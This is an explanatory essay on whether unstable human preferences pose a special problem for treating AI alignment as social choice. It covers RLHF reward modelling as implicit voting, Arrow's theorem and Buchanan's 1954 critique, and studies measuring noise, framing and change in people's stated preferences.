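# Whether unstable preferences are a special problem for treating AI alignment as social choice

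## What it means to treat alignment as social choice

AI alignment is the work of getting artificial intelligence systems to act in line with human intentions and values. It is harder to settle whose intentions and values those should be. Millions of people ask the same chatbot about religion, diets, politics and how frank to be with a grieving friend, and they disagree about what a good answer would be. Social choice theory is the formal study of rules that turn many people's preferences or votes into one collective ranking or decision. It goes back to French arguments about elections in the 1780s, and the American economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951. The social choice framing of alignment is the view that deciding how an AI system should behave is a problem of combining different people's preferences by a justified rule.

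An old objection to such rules is that people's preferences change too quickly for anyone to count them. Judging how much this matters for AI requires some background on how developers train models on human preferences, what Arrow proved, and how researchers connected the two.

### How training on human feedback works

The best-known way of putting human preferences into a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic process in three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow instructions. Second, they collect people's preferences between the model's outputs and use them to train a reward model, which gives each output a number meant to track how much people prefer it. Third, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model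 scores highly.

In the second step, a rater typically sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Some developers ask raters to compare more than two responses at a time. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, describe an OpenAI procedure in which each rater ranked four to nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

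To get from picks to numbers, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that statisticians first used for things like ranking tournament players. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Here r(A) is the reward of response A, and the prediction depends only on the gap r(A) − r(B). The formula predicts that raters choose A half the time if the gap is 0, about 73% of the time if it is 1, and about 95% if it is 3. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If 100 raters compare A with B and 60 choose A, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41.

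The third step can widen that gap considerably. Training pushes the language model toward high-reward responses, while a penalty holds it near the model it started from. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability for a response is its old probability multiplied by an exponential of the reward times a strength setting, as shown in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of the field by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026). Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give A or B. At a strength of 1, the 60–40 split among raters becomes odds of 1.5 to 1 in favor of A, and at a strength of 10 it becomes odds of about 58 to 1.

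Since RLHF became standard, training recipes have changed from a single three-step pipeline in 2022–2023 to recipes in 2026 that train many specialist models and merge them into one (Lambert and Timbers, 2026, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*). Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train directly on preference comparisons. Human comparisons are now one ingredient among several, but developers who use them still need some way to combine different people's answers.

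### One reward for many raters

The Bradley-Terry formula uses the same r for every rater. The 100 raters who split 60–40 may each be torn and pick A six times out of ten, or 60 of them may firmly want A and 40 firmly want B. Both groups produce the same pooled data and the same reward gap of 0.41.

RLHF is usually read in the first way, which treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy readings of a shared standard. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) object in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this suits questions with a common ground truth, whereas people can differ about how an AI system should behave because their values differ. When values differ, fitting one reward model settles the disagreement, so the fitting procedure is in effect a way of counting votes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this "the hidden ballot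 in the loss function", where the loss function is the measure of error that training tries to minimize.

Halpern and colleagues report that when each rater supplies only one comparison, the data cannot distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly into two strongly opposed camps. More data of the same kind won't always resolve this, but two comparisons from each rater can be enough under some conditions on the structure of people's preferences.

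### Profiles, rules and Arrow's theorem

Social choice theory starts from a profile, which is the list of all individuals' preference rankings at one moment. An aggregation rule is a function from profiles to a collective ranking or decision. Majority rule is one example, and a small case shows what can go wrong with it. Three people rank three possible responses from a chatbot:

- The first ranks A over B over C.
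- The second ranks B over C over A.
- The third ranks C over A over B.

The first and third people prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, and whichever response the group chooses, a majority would rather have another. Each person's own ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rankings are combined. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785.

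Arrow asked whether a better rule could avoid the trouble. He worked from requirements that a reasonable rule ought to meet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets them out in the form that is now standard. In plain words they are these:

- Universal domain: the rule must give a result for every profile that could turn up. With ties allowed there are 13 ways to rank three options, so three people can produce 2,197 different profiles, and the rule has to handle them all.
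- Collective rationality: the result must be a complete ranking of the options, with no cycles.
- Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers A to B, the collective ranking must put A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of A and B may depend only on how individuals order A and B, and never on where they put C.
- Non-dictatorship: there must be nobody whose strict preferences become the group's whatever everyone else thinks.

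Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five. Majority rule fails collective rationality, as the three-person case shows.

In 1954 the economist James Buchanan attacked the condition of collective rationality, arguing that it carries over to groups a property that belongs to individuals. Universal domain covers many preference profiles because Arrow wanted a rule that someone could choose before knowing what people prefer. The profiles stand for preferences that the same people might turn out to have. Each profile takes every person's ranking as given, so the condition is not a provision for people who change their minds.

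### The case for social choice in alignment

Researchers had proposed social choice as a tool for alignment before chatbots became popular. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes it as an attempt to combine individual views fairly, and calls the obstacles "formidable". According to Gabriel, voting procedures cannot settle the deeper questions of who counts and how to measure what they want. Gabriel also describes a democratic approach, in which people arrive at principles through voting, discussion and civic engagement.

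The current debate mostly dates from *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024), a position paper that grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. Conitzer and colleagues observe that RLHF assumes one true reward function behind everybody's answers. When those people differ, they argue, fitting a reward model amounts to a "rather intransparent or flawed form of preference aggregation". Someone has already decided who rates, by what criteria and with what weight, usually without presenting these choices as decisions about whose preferences prevail. Social choice theorists have studied such decisions for decades. Conitzer and colleagues expect that making them openly would yield fairer systems, better judgments on matters of fact, and wider acceptance.

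They do not claim that the theory supplies one right rule. In their account the usual lesson of Arrow's theorem is that a rule must give up some independence if it is to avoid dictators and people with vetoes, and that leaves many rules standing. They give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
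| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second. C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C with six, and then A beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs finds a cycle in the majority contests (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) and discards the narrowest victory, A's 12–11 win over B, so B wins. Three respectable rules therefore pick three different winners from the same rankings. The margins are also thin. If one of the two voters in the last row swapped C and B, B would win the Borda count.

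The paper mainly proposes making the aggregation of preferences explicit. In one version, a jury ranks the same set of responses, a rule merges the rankings, and developers then train the reward model on the result. In another, a model learns to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, and a rule combines the predicted ratings of a representative sample of the people the system affects. Conitzer and colleagues call both "reinforcement learning from collective human feedback".

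They also raise what became the standing objection. They write that methods for eliciting preferences often assume each person has well-defined, consistent preferences and reports them accurately apart from some random noise. Real people don't fit this assumption. One study they cite found that people asked to judge cases of kidney allocation can become indecisive because the question has moral weight. Correcting for such effects presumes that people have "true" values underneath. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether these values correspond to anything real, and whether someone could abuse the correction to remove inconvenient feedback, but they leave the questions open.

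### Which voting rule RLHF already uses

If fitting a reward model is a vote, the voting rule is the Borda count, which ranks responses by their average win rate against the others. To see why, suppose that developers know exactly what share of people prefers each response to each other one, and that the reward model may assign any number to any response. At the best fit, the average win rate that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts for a response must equal its average win rate in the data, since otherwise raising or lowering its reward would improve the fit. The predicted win rate rises with the reward, so a response with a higher average win rate in the data always gets a higher reward.

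Borda satisfies the Pareto condition but fails several others that many theorists want. Suppose three raters rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so the reward model ranks B first. Yet three of the five raters rank A first, and A beats each rival head to head. Pooling by Bradley-Terry therefore violates majority consistency (an option that most people rank first should win) and Condorcet consistency (an option that beats every other one in a majority vote should win). It also violates pairwise majority consistency (the collective ranking should follow the majority on every pair whenever a single ranking can). Whether this is bad depends on what one wants. Nobody ranked B last, and Borda tends to favor broadly acceptable responses, which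 its critics think leads to blandness.

When majority preferences form a cycle, the reward model cannot reproduce them, because no numbers satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). In the three-person case above, all three responses have the same average win rate, so they receive equal rewards, which do not reflect the two-to-one majorities.

The rule changes if developers first take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner of each vote. Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that the reward model then ranks responses by how many of these pairwise contests they win, a method known as the Copeland rule. In the five-rater example, A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. With complete rankings from every rater, this version satisfies Pareto and all the majority conditions above. Arrow's theorem still means that some condition must fail, and both Copeland and Borda fail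 independence. Many prominent deployments already flatten their labels this way to remove noise, according to Halpern and colleagues, and in doing so they choose a voting rule.

Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice although it fails many conditions in theory. Developers usually pay for one label per comparison. If exactly one rater judges each pair, ordinary RLHF and the Copeland version coincide, and RLHF satisfies pairwise majority and Condorcet consistency, though not Pareto. They call this "largely incidental", a by-product of cost. It is also a weak guarantee, since the "majority" on each pair is one person on one occasion, and the data would not show whether that person would have answered differently the next day.

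### Where elections and reward models part ways

All of this treats training like an election. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list ways the two differ. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot has an unlimited number of possible prompts and responses. Voters commonly submit a ballot covering every candidate, but each rater sees a different small sample of response pairs, and the raters may not resemble the public. An election picks a winner, whereas RLHF has to produce a function that can score responses nobody has rated. Halpern and colleagues add that what ultimately matters is how the trained language model behaves, and that a reward model that treats raters fairly may still produce a language model that does not.

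Because RLHF has to score unseen responses, it can violate even the Pareto condition. Ge and colleagues studied reward models that compute a response's reward as a weighted sum of its numerical features. They proved that the usual training methods can rank B above A even when every rater prefers A. This can happen because the same weights have to serve every comparison. Training penalizes large weights where raters disagree, because they make the model confidently wrong about some raters' preferences. This limits the size of the weights, and training fits them mainly to the comparisons that are most frequent or involve the largest differences in features. In the counterexample, raters disagree over three widely separated responses, each of which has a near-copy. Everyone prefers one of the near-copies to its original, but the two differ so slightly that the larger disagreement determines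 the weights, which rank the original higher.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that Pareto can still fail with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Pareto holds for weighted-sum rewards in the idealized case where the comparisons point evenly in all directions and have equal length, but pairwise majority consistency can fail even there. The proofs establish that failure is possible but do not estimate how often it happens in the far larger reward models that companies use. Pareto also applies only when all raters agree on a pair, which is rare when there are many of them. Hollender and Kraiczy think Pareto matters more where the "voters" are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness,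 which might well all favor the same response.

By the middle of 2026, much of the research had moved on to which rule to use and how to build it into training. Halpern and colleagues describe several lines of work. One reduces the influence of near-identical responses, which otherwise shift the rewards of all other responses just because there are many of them. Another, Nash learning from human feedback, drops the single score and trains toward a mix of responses that no alternative beats on average. In the three-person cycle, it would give each response a third of the time. Others train several reward models for different groups, or one for each user. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, still argue that RLHF "largely sidesteps" the social choice question, and propose choosing a rule by its effects on each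 person's welfare.

These methods all take people's preferences as given. Dai and Fleisig list fixed voters with fixed preferences among the common assumptions of social choice theory, and they keep preferences fixed in their own model. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) rejects that assumption. It argues that interacting with an AI system helps to construct people's preferences, so a system that matches their preferences at one moment may misrepresent what they are committed to over time. This objection does not involve voting, and it would apply to an assistant with one user. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise criticizes preference-based alignment for a single person before it discusses combining the preferences of many people.

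The objection from unstable preferences is that a voting rule needs a profile, which lists each voter's preferences, and that people have no settled preferences to give if they make them up when asked, revise them later, and change them through discussion or through the AI system itself. The parity reply is that every form of value learning depends on the same unsettled answers, so their instability is no special reason to reject voting models. Value learning here means any method that infers what an AI system should aim at from human choices, ratings or statements. The objection counts specially against voting models only if combining many people's preferences suffers from instability in a way, or to a degree, that some available rival avoids.

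## What Buchanan objected to in 1954 and how Arrow replied

The objection from unstable preferences has a forerunner in a ten-page article by James Buchanan, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 1986. The article appeared in April 1954, three years after Arrow's book. Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, made five claims that are easy to run together:

- Only individuals can be rational or irrational, so it is a mistake to ask whether a group is.
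- A way of making decisions is different from a ranking of outcomes, and a group can decide things without having a ranking.
- Democracy is government by discussion, and people's values change while they discuss.
- Majority cycles are useful, because they keep decisions provisional and stop one majority from ruling for good.
- Markets are not a form of collective choice, so Arrow was wrong to treat them like voting.

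Only the claim about discussion concerns changing preferences, and Buchanan's case against Arrow barely depends on it.

### Whether a group can be rational

If a dictator decides everything, society's choices can be as consistent as one person's. Arrow asked whether they could be equally consistent when voting or a market combines the wishes of many people. His condition of collective rationality requires this consistency.

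Buchanan thought it was confused to ask whether a group is rational, because calling it rational or irrational gives it "an organic existence apart from that of its individual components". People can pursue their aims well or badly, but a town has no aims beyond those of its residents. The blogger DBx (2017), in *Quotation of the Day*, quotes another sentence from the article, in which Buchanan traces both voting and markets to an individualist philosophy "which presumes no social utility".

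Buchanan also accused Arrow of confusing holding a vote with ranking every possible outcome. He therefore called "social welfare function", Arrow's term for an aggregation rule that produces a ranking, "singularly unfortunate". A town council can vote on budgets for fifty years without anyone being able to rank the options by the town's preference. On Buchanan's view, this is a problem only if someone needs the ranking for another purpose, such as measuring social welfare.

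Arrow replied in the 1963 second edition of his book. He wrote that the criticisms came from "misunderstandings of my position". He meant by collective rationality only that the choices a rule makes from any given set of individual rankings fit a single ordering. He added that Buchanan, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), written with the economist Gordon Tullock, put great stress on choosing a constitution. A constitution limits how a group may decide things, so choosing one looks a lot like a social choice.

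Denis (2017), in *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, quotes this reply and takes Arrow's side. Denis calls Buchanan's remarks about organic groups "utterly misplaced", since Arrow was asking only whether the ranking a rule produces is consistent. Arrow's earlier work supports Denis, because it shows that Arrow also rejected the idea of a group mind. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow wrote that society's ranking will generally change when individuals' values change. He thought that anyone who denied this had to believe in a social good that exists regardless of what people want. He linked that belief to Plato and noted that people had used it to justify rule by elites.

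A better objection, close to Buchanan's, is to ask why the list should be consistent at all. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A seems confused, but three people with orderly rankings can produce the same cycle by voting without any of them being confused. Arrow had already half conceded this in a 1950 footnote, where he said that rationality was the only part of what he meant by a "satisfactory" method that seemed "at all in dispute". He kept the assumption because the consequences of dropping it were "so radical" that it seemed worth first exploring what followed from keeping it.

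### Cycles as protection for minorities

Buchanan went further and argued that cycles are a good thing. An example from Boettke and Leeson, in *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, helps to show why. A city council has three members, who must decide what to do with a vacant lot:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Park | Garage | School |
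| 2 | Garage | School | Park |
| 3 | School | Park | Garage |

This is Condorcet's cycle again: the park beats the garage, the garage beats the school and the school beats the park.

Suppose the council can revisit its decision every year and starts with the park. The next year, members 2 and 3 replace the park with the school. The year after that, members 1 and 2 replace the school with the garage, and then members 1 and 3 bring back the park. Over three years, each member gets their first choice once and their last choice once, and each is on the winning side of two votes out of three. If instead two members rank the park first and the third ranks it last, there is no cycle, so the park wins and the third member loses every year.

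Buchanan wrote that a free society can accept majority rule because it allows "a sort of jockeying back and forth among alternatives", in which "a new and temporary majority grouping" can always overturn a decision. Boettke and Leeson agree, and add that these shifting coalitions push people to compromise to win others over. In a later essay, which Econlib quotes, Buchanan said that a settled result under majority rule would permanently impose the majority's will on the minority, and that he preferred "a guaranteed rotation of outcomes".

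The political scientist William Riker drew nearly the opposite lesson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who follow Riker take Arrow's theorem to show that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is an incoherent illusion. Buchanan could agree that no such will exists, but he thought democracy had never needed one.

A cycle does not guarantee the rotation that Buchanan's defense relies on. Suppose the council votes only once, in two rounds. If the park faces the garage first, the park wins and then loses to the school. If the garage faces the school first, the garage wins and then loses to the park. If the school faces the park first, the school wins and then loses to the garage. The option left out of the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the result.

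Minorities get their turn only if the council votes repeatedly, losers can put forward proposals, and decisions are easy to reverse. It would be hard, for example, to replace a school with a parking garage every third year. The council's ability to reopen its decisions protects the minority, and a cycle helps only by ensuring that some majority always wants to change the current one.

### How much the complaint about fixed values matters

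Buchanan complained that Arrow's analysis had no "time dimension". If democracy is government by discussion, people's values change as they decide, so a ranking computed from their initial values may be out of date by the end. This part of the article comes closest to the modern objection.

It is a small part, however. Boettke and Leeson, who are sympathetic to Buchanan, sum up his criticism of Arrow in two points, that nobody should have expected a coherent social choice and that cycles are nothing to worry about. Neither point involves anyone's preferences changing. In the vacant lot example, the council's decision changes every year although no member's ranking does.

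Buchanan also took individual preferences as given in his later theory. In the fourth chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, available online as Econlib's *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, he and Tullock assume that each person can rank the possible results of collective action without cycles. They mention that some experiments had cast doubt on this assumption, but keep it because, they argue, the order we see in politics and markets would otherwise be "wholly inexplicable". In the same chapter they reject collective rationality, seeing no reason to expect order in a group's decisions or to think such order desirable.

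Discussion mattered to Buchanan in other ways. *Democracy by Discussion, Not Debate* starts from a letter he wrote in 1960 and argues that free inquiry and the ability to take part in collective choice were at the heart of his approach to social science. But that is a view about how people should investigate and decide, and it does not show that someone who counts votes has made a mistake.

Arrow had raised the problem of changing values himself before Buchanan's 1954 article, in the opening chapter of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he treats people's values as fixed inputs, "not capable of being altered by the nature of the decision process itself". He describes this as the standard view in economic theory and classical liberalism, but notes that the economists Thorstein Veblen, J. M. Clark and Frank Knight had called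 it unrealistic. Knight taught Buchanan, and Rizzo (2013), in *James M. Buchanan*, describes Buchanan as Knight's intellectual heir.

Arrow also explained that he made the assumption because, if the method of choice can change people's values, it becomes much harder to say "what is meant by one method's being preferable to another". Suppose people who vote by one method come to like the results it tends to produce, and the same happens with a rival method. Each method then does well when judged by the values it has encouraged, and the values people started with are only one of several possible standards for comparing the two.

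Buchanan did not answer this difficulty, but his argument suggests a way around it. He judged majority rule partly by whether the people who lose today can win tomorrow. Someone can check that without knowing how well the results satisfy anybody's preferences, so the test still works when voting changes what people want. The test is narrow, though, because a method could give everybody a turn at winning and still make bad decisions.

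### Today's choice and tomorrow's

Denis's most important criticism is of Buchanan's view that, without cycles, a majority would make a definite and irreversible decision. Denis replies that Arrow's ranking covers only the outcomes a group could bring about today, given what its members want today. Tomorrow the costs may differ, and people may know more or want other things. The group will then choose again, whether or not today's ranking contained a cycle. On this view, Buchanan was wrong to contrast provisional decisions with permanent ones, because Arrow's theorem does not concern permanence.

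This is correct as a reading of the theorem. Arrow's function gives a ranking for each profile, so when the profile changes, the ranking can change too. In 1950 he described citizens as free to choose among the options "by varying their values". Suppose member 1 of the council comes to like parks less and now ranks the garage first, the park second and the school third. The garage then beats each of the other options by two votes to one. The cycle has disappeared, and the new ranking reflects what the members now want. Arrow's conditions don't require the council to keep an earlier result.

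Denis's reply is weaker when preferences stay the same. Arrow introduced his problem in 1950 with a community that must choose repeatedly among disarmament, cold war and hot war, though not all three are always available. A rational community, he wrote, would rank the three "once for all" and then always take the highest available option. He compared this to a consumer with constant wants facing changing prices. The ranking lasts in that setting, so people who dislike the top option lose every time it is available and face the kind of permanent majority that worried Buchanan. Buchanan overstated the problem, but he had some basis for it in Arrow's own account.

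Buchanan's claims fit together awkwardly, because the more weight one puts on changing values, the weaker his defense of cycles becomes. Where people often change their minds, even a rule that never produces cycles will give different results at different times, so a minority has some hope without cycles. Cycles help minorities most where everyone's preferences are settled.

Changing values could even make Arrow's task easier. In 1950 he suggested giving up the demand that a rule work for a wide range of preferences, and relying on people to share social and ethical norms similar enough to avoid cycles. Cycles should become rarer if discussion brings people's values closer together, but could become more common if it drives people apart or leaves them with more varied rankings. We can't infer which will happen from Buchanan's point that values change.

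### Whether markets are different

Finally, Buchanan claimed that the theorem applies to voting but not to markets. Shoppers each pick their own groceries without having to agree on what to buy, so market choice is "just as consistent as, and no more consistent than" the individual choices behind it.

Arrow had treated voting and markets as two "methods of amalgamating the tastes of many individuals", and thought his result covered both. Denis agrees. People who trade for their own benefit also determine, without intending to, how society divides its resources, and it makes sense to ask whether those divisions form a consistent ranking.

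Denis also says that Buchanan misread a passage he relied on, in which Arrow calls a preference relation incomplete. Arrow was describing what an observer could work out about a person's preferences by knowing only that the person prefers more goods to fewer. Such an observer could not tell whether the person would give up some bread for more wine, but the person could still have a complete ranking.

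Denis sketches what may be a better argument for Buchanan's conclusion. Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule receives only rankings, with no information about how strongly people feel compared with one another. Prices carry more information than rankings. If one buyer will pay £5 for the last item in a shop and another will pay £6, the market gives it to the second buyer. Offers are an imperfect measure of how strongly people feel, since a poorer buyer might want the item more but be unable to pay. Still, markets may fall outside the theorem because they use amounts of money. Voting methods could fall outside it in the same way, for example by giving each voter a limited budget of votes to spread over many issues. The distinction would then be between methods that use only rankings and methods that use comparable amounts, which would include markets and some kinds of voting.

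Buchanan and Tullock described another difference in 1962 that bears more directly on unstable preferences. A shopper gets what they choose and pays for it, while a voter gets whatever the group decides, whether or not they vote. They thought this gives voters more opportunity to "choose without having considered the alternatives carefully".

If Buchanan and Tullock are right, people's answers may be less settled when they answer as one voter among many, and that would be a problem specific to collective decisions. They argued from people's incentives and gave no measurements. It is also unclear how far their argument applies to AI training. Paid raters often judge chatbot responses that they will never use, so they too have little at stake, but that would be just as true if a developer collected their ratings for a purpose other than combining preferences.

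### What the 1954 argument supports

In 1954 Buchanan defended majority voting and attacked the demand for one consistent and lasting ranking for a whole society. Someone who uses his article to argue against voting on how AI systems should behave has to explain why changes in people's values are a reason not to count their votes. Buchanan concluded nearly the opposite, that majority rule suited a free society because the majority could change.

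The pooled reward model is the closest thing in AI training to what Buchanan attacked. Because it scores every response, it automatically meets Arrow's requirement of collective rationality, even when the raters' majority preferences form a cycle and the scores must contradict some of them.

Buchanan had no such complaint about individuals. Denis points out that in another 1954 article, Buchanan defined individual rationality in the usual way, as being able to rank the options without cycles. By that standard, a reward model for a single user would be fine, at least in principle, but a single reward model for everybody would be suspect. His objection is therefore specific to combining many people's preferences. It doesn't depend on those preferences being unstable, since it would be just as strong if no rater's answers ever changed.

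The objection also does not apply to many kinds of voting. A developer could ask people to vote on particular questions about a chatbot's behavior and reopen the questions regularly, without claiming to have found the public's overall ranking. Nash learning from human feedback does without a single ranking too, since it trains a model toward a mix of responses. Buchanan might have preferred that to a single score, but it is not what he meant by rotation. The odds of each response stay fixed until someone retrains the model, and people who dislike them cannot form a new majority in the meantime.

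Buchanan's remarks about markets also suggest that people could have separate assistants, which would avoid a collective decision wherever one person's assistant does not affect anyone else. Arrow and Denis would presumably answer that the combined effect of millions of assistants is still a social outcome, and that people will disagree about whether it is good.

### Buchanan's later view of individuals

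By 1979 Buchanan no longer assumed that individuals have settled rankings. In "Natural and Artifactual Man", which Rizzo discusses in detail, he proposed the "radical notion" that even individual people lack clearly defined goals until they choose. Economists usually assume that people already know what they prefer and pick the best option they can afford. Buchanan thought that people work out what they want as they choose, and become somewhat different people by doing so. In 1982 he applied the same idea to markets, arguing that the pattern of prices and trades a market produces can't be calculated beforehand from people's preferences, because people are still forming those preferences while they trade.

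Rizzo illustrates this with medical decisions. Someone writing a living will, which sets out the treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves, often has no existing preference and has to form one by thinking about it. On the usual account, doctors should ask for consent because it is a good way to learn what the patient wants. On Buchanan's account, consent also matters because patients form and express their own will by giving it. Buchanan made the same argument about freedom in general: "Man wants liberty to become the man he wants to become."

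Rizzo agrees with Buchanan only in part. Assuming that people have existing preferences may be good enough for familiar, repeated choices, and Rizzo expects many readers to resist Buchanan's call to stop defending liberty as a means of getting what one wants. Buchanan describes people as making their own preferences, but whoever describes the options may strongly influence a preference that forms during a choice. Rizzo replies that a way of framing a choice influences us only if we accept it, and that we can reject it or invent another. That reply seems inadequate when people do not notice the framing.

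The later view supports the objection from unstable preferences much better than the 1954 article does. It also removes the contrast Buchanan relied on between individuals with consistent rankings and groups without them. If individuals also lack settled rankings, a developer who studies one user's choices to learn what that user really wants has the same problem as one who polls a million people.

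Conitzer and colleagues suggested that a model could predict how people would rate a response and combine the predictions. But if choosing is valuable partly because people form their preferences by doing it, even correct predictions would lose that value, because nobody would have made up their mind. The same is true of a personal assistant that correctly predicts what its one user would decide and acts without asking.

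## Five ways preferences can be unstable

The word "unstable" covers more than Buchanan's later idea that people have no settled goals until they choose. Suppose a rater prefers chatbot response A to B on Monday, then B to A on Thursday. The rater may have been more or less guessing both times, or may have thought about it and changed their mind. Thursday's form may have asked for a score out of ten instead of a choice. The rater may also have heard how everyone else voted, or spent three days using an assistant that writes like B. A developer should treat these cases differently, and most of them have nothing to do with voting.

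### What an answer depends on

We can write a person's answer as

$$a = a(q, f, t, c, s)$$

Here q is the question, such as which of two responses is better. The format f includes the wording, the order of the options and the kind of scale. The date is t. The collective process c consists of the voting rule, the other voters and whatever the person knows about their votes. The AI system the person uses is s.

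People don't always give the same answer even when none of these changes, so let p(q, f, t, c, s) be the probability that the person picks A. The question q stays fixed throughout, because a different answer to a different question isn't instability.

| Kind of instability | Definition | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | p is neither 0 nor 1, so answers can differ although nothing has changed | Someone who can barely tell two white paints apart picks one, and a minute later picks the other |
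| Construction by format | p changes when only f changes | A patient agrees to an operation on hearing that 90 in 100 people survive it, but hesitates on hearing that 10 in 100 die |
| Revision over time | p changes when only t changes | A lifelong meat-eater gradually comes to think that eating meat is wrong |
| Dependence on the collective process | p changes when only c changes | Someone wants Thai food but votes for pizza after learning that nobody else will vote for Thai |
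| Influence by the system | p changes when only s changes | Someone uses an assistant that writes long, effusive emails, and after a few months short ones seem rude to them |

These definitions concern the answers people give, because an aggregation rule receives only those answers. The pizza voter still prefers Thai food, but a developer who sees only the vote cannot know that. Buchanan's 1954 complaint that people's values change while they discuss what to do concerns only dependence on the collective process.

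I have defined the kinds by probabilities because a single switched answer reveals very little.

Someone who picks A 80% of the time, without ever changing their mind, will give different answers about a third of the time when asked the same question twice (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%). Evidence for any other kind of instability has to show more change than noise alone would produce.

### Telling noise from format

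An obvious way to measure noise is to ask people the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten participants judged the same pairs of AI responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 68% of 75 comparisons.

We should expect 68% agreement if nobody changed their mind and each answer matched the person's real preference 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Flipping coins would give 50%. The result is also compatible with less noise and some real changes of mind over the three days. Slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the strong ones when they tested their models.

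A shorter interval helps to separate error from real changes in preference. Psychologists who study choices between gambles use "true and error" models, which assume that errors on different occasions are independent and that true preferences don't change over short periods. Under these assumptions, any disagreement between answers given close together must be error. Fisher, Larue and Schmidt (2025), in *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks*, applied these models to an experiment in which 100 people faced each trial twice.

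Suppose people contradict their earlier answers 10% of the time when asked again in the same session and 18% of the time when asked a week later. If a share r of them really changed their minds during the week, those people will contradict their earlier answers 90% of the time, and everyone else 10% of the time. Then 0.9r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.18, so r is 10%. This calculation overestimates r if a bad mood sways all of someone's answers on one day, because their errors are then not independent and the mood is counted as a change of mind.

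Detecting construction by format requires asking the same person the same thing in two ways at about the same time. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *PRISM-X* with 530 people from 52 countries. Each participant talked with four chatbots side by side, then ranked them and rated each from 0 to 100. A person's top-ranked chatbot also had their highest rating in only 68.8% of trials, although both answers came from the same sitting and concerned the same conversations. Explicit preferences agreed even less with behavior, such as which chatbot people spoke to first, with the same favorite on both measures only 30–39% of the time.

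Some of this disagreement is probably noise. The experiment did not have people rank the same conversations twice, so it doesn't show how often their rankings would have changed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that few training datasets allow such checks, which need repeated items, varied wording and randomized order.

### Telling revision from influence

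Kirk and colleagues also showed participants short statements they had written in 2023 about how they wanted AI to behave. About 22 months after writing them, 92% agreed that the statements still reflected their preferences. Just under half made edits, most of them small.

This suggests that people's general wishes are fairly stable, though agreeing with your old statement is easier than writing the same one again. It is also weak evidence about particular choices, since someone can want honest, balanced answers for years and still waver over which of two responses is more balanced.

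Over the same period, the share of participants who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%. Only the wish for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42% to 50% of participants. This could be revision over time, since people might have come to want such guidance anyway. It could also be influence by the system, since people who use chatbots every day may learn to expect it. The data can't separate these two explanations because the date and the system changed together.

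An experiment could measure how AI assistants influence people's preferences. Researchers would randomly assign people to different assistants for several months and then ask everyone the same questions. This would show the average influence on a group, but not whether an assistant changed any particular person's mind, because nobody can live through the same months both with and without it. A similar experiment would show whether preferences depend on the collective process. Researchers would put the same question to randomly chosen groups under different voting rules, or tell only some groups how others had voted.

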